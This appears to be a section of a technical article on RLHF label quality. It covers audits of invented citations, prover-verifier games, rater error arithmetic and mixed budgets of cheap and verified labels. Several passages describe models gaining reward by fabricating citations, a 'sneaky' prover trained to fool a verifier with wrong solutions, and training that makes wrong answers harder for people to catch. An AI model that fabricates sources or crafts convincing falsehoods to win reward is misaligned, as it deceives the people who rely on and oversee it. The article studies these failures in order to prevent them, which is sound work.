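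All of this assumes that the penalty reaches the false claim. It may not if the developer uses the audits only to train a reward model, which then scores new answers without checking them. Suppose an audit covers every citation in the training data and makes no mistakes, and 10% of the citations are invented. If the reward model sees only the text, and the invented sources look just like real ones, the best it can do is to give every citation the average reward:

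0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5

An invented citation still earns 0.5, so the system gains by adding more. If the share of invented citations in new audit data rises to 30%, the average falls to −0.5, and the system gains by dropping all its citations, including the real ones. More auditing can't fix this, because the reward model lacks the information to tell real citations from invented ones. Naboulsi's small preference model had the same limitation.

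The developer can avoid the problem by looking up each citation during training and giving the result to the reward model along with the answer. Or it can subtract the penalty from the reward of the answer that failed an audit, without passing the penalty through a learned model. Either way, the audit has to cover answers from the current version of the system, since an older sample won't contain its newest fabrications.

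### Training solutions that people can check

Few experiments have trained a model under some form of checking and then tested whether people judge its output more accurately. The main one, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024), used school mathematics problems with known answers and two models from the GPT-4 family. The larger model, the prover, wrote solutions, and the smaller one, the verifier, predicted whether each solution was correct. The verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

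Training alternated between the two:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original prover and all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to play two roles. In the helpful role, it earns most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns most for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions, including the ones that fooled the verifier, go into the verifier's training data for the next round.

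The game aims for two properties. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them, and *soundness* means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution a prover could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised game, in which provers can write anything, reaches a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real models only approximate this ideal, but the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing wrong solution.

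The researchers asked 75 contractors to judge a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, spending at most 45 seconds on each. They collected 15,983 judgements after excluding four contractors who did no better than chance. For comparison, they trained another prover only to get the right answer. That prover solved the most problems, but its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

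The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge from round to round, and by the end people judged them about as accurately as they judged the original model's. The helpful prover also solved more problems than the original model, but its accuracy improved only about half as much as that of the prover trained only for right answers. The researchers call this loss a legibility tax.

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training against a reward that imitated human judgement made wrong answers harder for people to catch. Two of the many differences between the studies seem important. Kirchner and colleagues' reward depended on whether the answer was correct as well as on whether it convinced the judge, and they retrained the judge on the tricks that had fooled it. A developer with human raters could do something similar by adding each round's most convincing wrong answers to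 the raters' training and test items.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a veto, which gave the helpful prover a flat −2 for any wrong answer and the verifier's score for any right one. This worked less well than their main reward, which gave a flat penalty to any solution less convincing than average and used correctness to set the sign of the reward for the rest. They suspect that the veto let the helpful and sneaky provers drift into different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of the errors. They may not have found the best settings for the veto, and they did not test the resulting solutions on people.

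The study has other weaknesses. It used one set of fairly easy problems, all with known answers. The claim that people also found later sneaky solutions harder to catch comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue or practice could have affected their accuracy. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. A solver first learns only to get the right answer, and then a translator learns to rewrite the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it. The translator earns a reward in its faithful role only if it keeps the solver's answer, while its sneaky role is to argue for a wrong one.

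| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover trained in the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept nearly all of the solver's accuracy. The ordinary game did much worse here than in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, where Kim and Lee report accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% without it. Kim and Lee used smaller models, and they suggest that the single prover may also have done worse because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

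The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge them. The translator also keeps the solver's wrong answers, about 43% of the total, and a clear layout could make wrong answers easier to catch or more convincing.

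## Few verified labels or many cheap ones

A developer with $20,000 to spend on preference labels could buy 20,000 at $1 each from raters who judge quickly, or 4,000 at $5 each from raters who check the justifications first. A fivefold price is realistic, since checking six citations lengthened a rating from 2.4 minutes to 11.4 in the earlier example. The cheaper labels are wrong more often, and whether the larger number of them makes up for this depends largely on whether raters make different mistakes or the same ones.

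### What random errors cost

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A 55% of the time and answer B 45%. Among 100 careful labels, A leads by 10 on average. If raters also make random errors, each with probability e of choosing the opposite of what they would have chosen with care, A's average lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e, because each error moves a label from one answer to the other. The lead falls to 8 with 10% errors and to 4 with 30%.

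Chance also moves the lead, typically by about 10 labels in either direction, and the error rate hardly changes that amount. As the number of labels n grows, the expected lead grows in proportion to n, but the effect of chance grows only with √n. If the lead per label halves, the developer needs four times as many labels to see it equally clearly. For the expected lead to be twice the typical effect of chance, the developer needs 625 labels with 10% errors or 2,500 with 30%. Compared with an error-free label, a label on a close pair is therefore worth about

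(1 − 2e)²

which is 0.64 at 10% errors and 0.16 at 30%.

The same result follows from Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data pin down an unknown quantity. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, the information in one comparison under the Bradley-Terry formula is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a rater prefers A. Random errors multiply this by

(1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)), where q = e + (1 − 2e)p

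Here q is the probability that the label favours A once errors are included. On a close pair, p and q are both near one half, so only (1 − 2e)² remains. Errors do more damage on lopsided pairs. If careful raters would prefer A 90% of the time, one label with a 10% error rate is worth about six with a 30% error rate.

Real raters probably make more mistakes when two answers are close. The survey describes models that account for this by multiplying the reward difference by a number β that represents each rater's reliability. On close pairs, the information from a label is then proportional to β², so here too, a rater who is half as reliable provides a quarter as much information.

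### The break-even price

Let e_v and e_c be the error rates of verified and cheap labels. Verified labels give more information per dollar if

price of a verified label / price of a cheap label < ((1 − 2e_v) / (1 − 2e_c))²

| Errors in cheap labels | Break-even price ratio if 10% of verified labels are wrong | If 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 40% | 16.0 | 20.3 |

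When checking lowers throughput from 25 ratings an hour to 14, as in an earlier example, a verified label costs about 1.8 times as much as a cheap one. Reducing errors from 20% to 10% only just makes up for that extra cost. If a verified label cost five times as much, even a reduction from 30% to 10% wouldn't make up for it.

The answer depends heavily on the error rate of the cheap labels, which developers often don't know. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites a finding that 19 to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were wrong. If 10% of the verified labels are wrong, the break-even ratio is 1.7 when 19% of the cheap labels are wrong and 9.5 when 37% are.

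The price of a label should include the cost of producing the pair of answers. If writing a prompt and generating two answers costs another $1, a verified label costs $6 and a cheap one $2, so the ratio falls from 5 to 3. At that ratio, verification is worth the money if it cuts errors from 30% to 10%.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- Raters' mistakes are random, and unrelated to how convincing the wrong answer is.
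- The pairs are close, and both protocols use the same kinds of pairs.
- The developer has enough pairs to label, and the reward model still improves with more labels.
- Training makes good use of noisy labels instead of memorising the errors.

### New pairs or second opinions

With cheap labels, the developer can also ask several people about the same pair. If each of three raters is wrong 30% of the time at random, their majority is wrong 21.6% of the time. By the formula above, the majority label is worth 0.32 of an error-free label, while three single labels on three different pairs are worth 0.48 in total. Labeling new pairs is therefore better if the pairs cost nothing. If producing a pair costs as much as a label, the two options give about the same value for the money.

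Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, tested this trade-off on 12 datasets. They hid the true labels, simulated labellers who were wrong with a fixed probability, and trained decision trees on the simulated labels. In one test, labels were wrong 40% of the time and a new example cost three times as much as a label. For the same money, taking the majority of five labels per example beat using single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other.

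Relabelling existing examples sometimes helped more than labelling new ones, even when the new examples were free. With 100 mushroom examples and a 40% labelling error rate, relabelling improved the decision tree more. With 50 examples and a 20% error rate, labelling new examples was better. The formula doesn't predict the first result, probably because a decision tree uses noisy labels less efficiently than the formula assumes.

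These experiments isolated label quality well because the data source, format and learning algorithm stayed the same. But the label errors were simulated as random and independent. Sheng and colleagues expected real labellers to make correlated errors and left that problem for later work.

Other studies of simple classification tasks also found that second opinions become more useful as errors become more common. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, found this on a fixed budget when they added controlled errors to a set of handwritten digits. *ActiveLab* (2023) reports that relabelling appeared vital once more than 20% of labels were wrong. Conversely, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reports that labelling many examples once is better when examples are cheap and raters are good enough.

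Which examples are relabelled also matters. In Sheng and colleagues' tests with 40% errors, spreading extra labels evenly gave an average accuracy of 73.7%. Adding them to examples on which both the existing labels and a trained model were uncertain gave 79.5%. A cruder rule, relabelling the examples whose labels were most evenly split, eventually produced worse labels than spreading the extra labels evenly, because it put most of them on a few disputed examples and never returned to those that everyone had labelled wrongly.

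A majority vote can also be less accurate than one good rater. If three raters are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so the developer would get more accurate labels from the best rater alone.

*Deep Active Re-Labeling* (2026) proposes asking the same expert again because it considers this equivalent in probability to asking several people. That is reasonable for slips of attention but not for misconceptions, which the expert will probably repeat. Researchers on SciArena, for example, nearly always repeated their own verdicts.

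### When raters share the error

Suppose a wrong answer contains an invented statistic that sounds authoritative, and a rater who doesn't check it has only a 35% chance of picking the right answer. The raters work separately and never influence one another, but the same statistic misleads most of them. The probability that a majority of five picks the right answer is

10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² + 5 × 0.35⁴ × 0.65 + 0.35⁵ ≈ 0.24

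With 15 raters it falls to 11%, and with 25 to 6%.

More labels don't help the reward model either. Random errors shrink the difference between two answers' rewards, but the right answer stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. On this deceptive pair, however, the best fit puts the wrong answer ahead by ln(65/35), or 0.62. With 20 labels, the 95% interval for its lead runs from about −0.3 to 1.5, so the right answer could still be ahead. With 1,000 labels, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.75, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

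Voting before training makes the mistake larger as well as more certain. If the developer replaces every five labels with their majority, 76% of the resulting labels favour the wrong answer, and its lead grows from 0.62 to 1.18. Suppose the language model starts by giving both answers equally often, and the penalty for moving away from that starting point is τ = 0.5. It then gives the wrong answer 78% of the time after training on single labels and 91% of the time after training on majority labels.

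The average error rate does not show whether raters' errors are concentrated on deceptive pairs. An average of 29% could mean that raters are wrong 29% of the time on every pair, or that they are wrong 20% of the time on ordinary pairs and 65% of the time on the fifth of pairs that are deceptive. Cheap labels are reasonable to buy in the first case but will teach a false preference in the second.

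### How label quality changes trained models

Gao and colleagues measured how random errors in training labels affect language models. They had a language model write pairs of summaries or chat replies, then labelled the pairs using the scores of a larger reward model, which they treated as the truth. They corrupted a chosen share of the labels and trained the language model on the result. They measured success by how often the reward model scored the language model's answers higher after this training than before.

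When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, another 10 points of error lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly with 45% errors but did harm at 50%. These results fit the formula reasonably well, which puts the value of a label at 0.04 with 40% errors and 0.01 with 45%. At low error rates, the researchers probably had enough labels to make up for the errors.

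This experiment isolates label quality almost completely, because the pairs, format and model stayed the same. However, it covers only three kinds of noise: random flips, mistakes that become more likely on close pairs, and random errors in the scores. None of these is a consistent preference for a feature such as an invented statistic, so the finding that low error rates cause only mild losses may not apply to deceptive justifications.

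Gao and colleagues also tried removing the least certain labels. This improved results for two of the three kinds of noise, even when they removed more than half the pairs, but it didn't help with random flips. They calculated certainty from the same scores that defined the correct labels, and a real developer doesn't have those scores. A filter based on a flawed reward model would be less useful, and would keep any wrong labels that the model scored as certain.

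The best evidence on verification by people comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They built reward models from a collection of 40 million preference pairs, most with labels of uncertain quality. To test how much checking helps, they had the same annotators work on three sets of pairs with similar task types and similar levels of objectivity and controversy. For the first set, annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw AI-written notes on the task and the qualities a good response should have. For the third, they followed the full protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and have an AI model run any code.

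| Labels added to the starting data | Average score on reward model benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 71.0 |
| People with no extra help | 71.4 |
| People with notes on each task | 72.1 |
| People with notes and the full verification protocol | 74.2 |

The annotators, format and model were the same, and the sources were closely matched. The researchers also trained reward models on the three sets before the test, and the models' scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain from unaided labels is therefore too small to interpret, but the 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is hard to attribute to the choice of pairs. The protocol combined notes, search and AI assistants, so the test can't show which mattered most. It also compared labels without equalizing their cost. If a fully verified label takes five times as long, the fair comparison is with five times as many unaided labels.

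In this project, adding another 12 million uncurated pairs to the much smaller starting set did not improve the reward model. Adding curated data improved it steadily. Curation changed which pairs were in the training set as well as the quality of their labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of verification. The researchers also improved the model slightly by reversing labels that their process had rejected and adding those pairs back, which suggests that many of those labels had been wrong.

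In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) trained a model to describe images using a small dataset of about 1,400 responses in which people had corrected invented details. A typical response had 64 words and two or three corrections. The original and corrected versions formed a preference pair that differed only where the original was wrong, so training targeted those errors.

Human judges found invented content in 55.5% of responses from the model trained on these 1,400 corrections, compared with 72.6% for LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on 10,000 human preferences. But the two systems had different base models and training methods. Yu and colleagues' base model started at 74.7%, and ordinary training on questions about images lowered that to 65.1% before any corrections. Half of the total improvement therefore came from that earlier training.

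A fairer test used the same base model and compared the corrections with 2,200 overall rankings from the LLaVA-RLHF project. Training on 200 corrections reduced invented content about as much as training on all the rankings. This test didn't isolate label quality either, because a correction shows the model a better response as well as identifying a worse one, and the corrected responses came from the same model the researchers were training. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that labels on a model's own outputs usually work better than labels on another model's. On this task, one correction was worth about 11 rankings, so corrections were better value if each cost less than 11 times as much as a ranking.

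### Verifying the pairs that need it

A mixed design uses cheap labels for most pairs, and the rest of the budget goes to verified labels for pairs where the cheap ones are likely to be wrong. This resembles routing by confidence, except that the verified labels can also correct the cheap ones.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, describe one way to find the suspect labels:

1. A language model labels every pair.
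2. The developer trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score the same pairs.
3. Software ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. Strong agreement suggests that a label fits the general pattern, while disagreement suggests a mistake.
4. Software reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly. People relabel the next most doubtful group, and the most trusted labels stay as they are.
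5. The developer trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the process.

On two public datasets, Xu and colleagues report matching the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7% of the human work. Models trained on the resulting labels did better than those trained on the full set of human labels. But the target was ordinary human preference rather than a verified verdict, so a label counts as correct if it matches what people chose, even if a convincing justification misled them.

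The method can also miss errors that the language model makes consistently. If the language model consistently labels answers with invented statistics as better, the reward model will learn to score them higher too. Its scores will then strongly match the wrong labels, which will go into the trusted group that people mostly don't review. Xu and colleagues do have people check a sample from this group, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data and is meant to catch a badly misaligned labeller, not a rare error that both models share.

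*Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda et al., 2024) describes a model trained to predict how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels. The developer uses those predictions to decide which pairs to send to people. These human labels also need verification if the aim is to stop rewarding false justifications.

Disagreement among cheap raters isn't enough to identify deceptive pairs either. If each rater independently has a 65% chance of being misled, three raters unanimously choose the wrong answer 27% of the time. If the chance is 90%, they do so 73% of the time, so raters are less likely to disagree about the more deceptive pairs. It is better to screen for causes of error, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim or a fault reported by an AI critic.

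Once the developer has verified some pairs of a suspect kind, it can give those labels enough weight to outweigh the cheap ones. Suppose verified labels on deceptive pairs are right 90% of the time and cheap ones 35%. On average, each verified label shifts the total towards the right answer by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and each cheap label shifts it towards the wrong one by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If there are ten cheap labels for every verified one, the cheap labels shift the total by 3, so each verified label needs more than 3/0.8 = 3.75 times the weight of a cheap one for the total to favour the right answer.

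The developer can also correct cheap labels. If raters are wrong 65% of the time on a certain kind of pair, reversing their labels makes them right 65% of the time. Verifying about 85 such pairs would give the developer an 80% chance of showing that most of the cheap labels on them were wrong. The developer must be able to identify these pairs, because reversing the labels on ordinary pairs would make most of those labels wrong.

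Every mixed design also needs a verified sample chosen at random. The suspect pairs can't reveal the overall error rate, because the developer chose them for being likely to contain errors, and they say nothing about mistakes the screen missed. Verified labels contain mistakes too, so the rate at which they disagree with cheap labels, d, is not itself the cheap error rate. If the two kinds of label err independently,

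e_c = (d − e_v) / (1 − 2e_v)

With 30% disagreement and 10% errors in the verified labels, the cheap error rate is 25%.

This sample is best started early. Lambert describes a contract in which labels arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches for poor quality. Verifying a random part of the first batch gives the developer an estimate of the error rate while it can still change how it spends the rest of its budget.

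### One budget, three allocations

The developer with $20,000 can now compare three plans. Suppose a fifth of the pairs are deceptive and producing a pair costs nothing. Suppose also that cheap raters are wrong on 20% of ordinary pairs and 65% of deceptive ones, while verified labels are wrong on 10% of both.

In the mixed plan, the developer has 10,000 pairs. Screening software flags 60% of the deceptive pairs and 10% of the ordinary ones, 2,000 in all, and the developer verifies all of them for $10,000. Cheap labels for the other 8,000 cost $8,000. The developer spends the last $2,000 verifying a random 400 of those 8,000 and replaces their cheap labels with the verified ones.

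| Plan | Value of labels on ordinary pairs, in error-free labels | Labels on deceptive pairs that favour the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 cheap labels | 5,760 | 35% |
| 4,000 verified labels | 2,048 | 90% |
| Mixed plan | 3,205 | 69% |

On ordinary pairs, a verified label is worth at most 1.8 times the price of a cheap one, but here it costs five times as much. If there were no deceptive pairs, the developer should buy only cheap labels. The fully verified plan spends four-fifths of its budget on ordinary pairs, where cheap labels would be the better purchase, but its labels strongly favour the right answer on the pairs that matter most for deception.

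The mixed plan gives about 50% more information on ordinary pairs than the fully verified one and still favours the right answer on deceptive pairs. Giving verified labels three times the weight of cheap ones would raise their share from 69% to 81%. The mixed plan looks like the best of the three for a developer who mainly wants to stop rewarding convincing but wrong justifications but can't neglect everything else.

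That depends on the screening, though. If the software flagged pairs at random, only 48% of the labels on deceptive pairs would favour the right answer, and the reward model would learn a slight preference for the wrong one. Even with the better screen, the 69% is an average over the deceptive pairs that the software caught and those it missed. If the missed pairs share a feature that the caught ones lack, such as accurate quotes taken out of context, only 38% of the labels on them favour the right answer.

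The random sample gives the developer a chance to notice this. About 40 of its 400 pairs should be deceptive ones that the screen missed, and cheap raters will have misjudged about 26 of those. Someone has to read the disagreements and work out what these pairs have in common, so that the developer can update the screen to detect it in the next batch.
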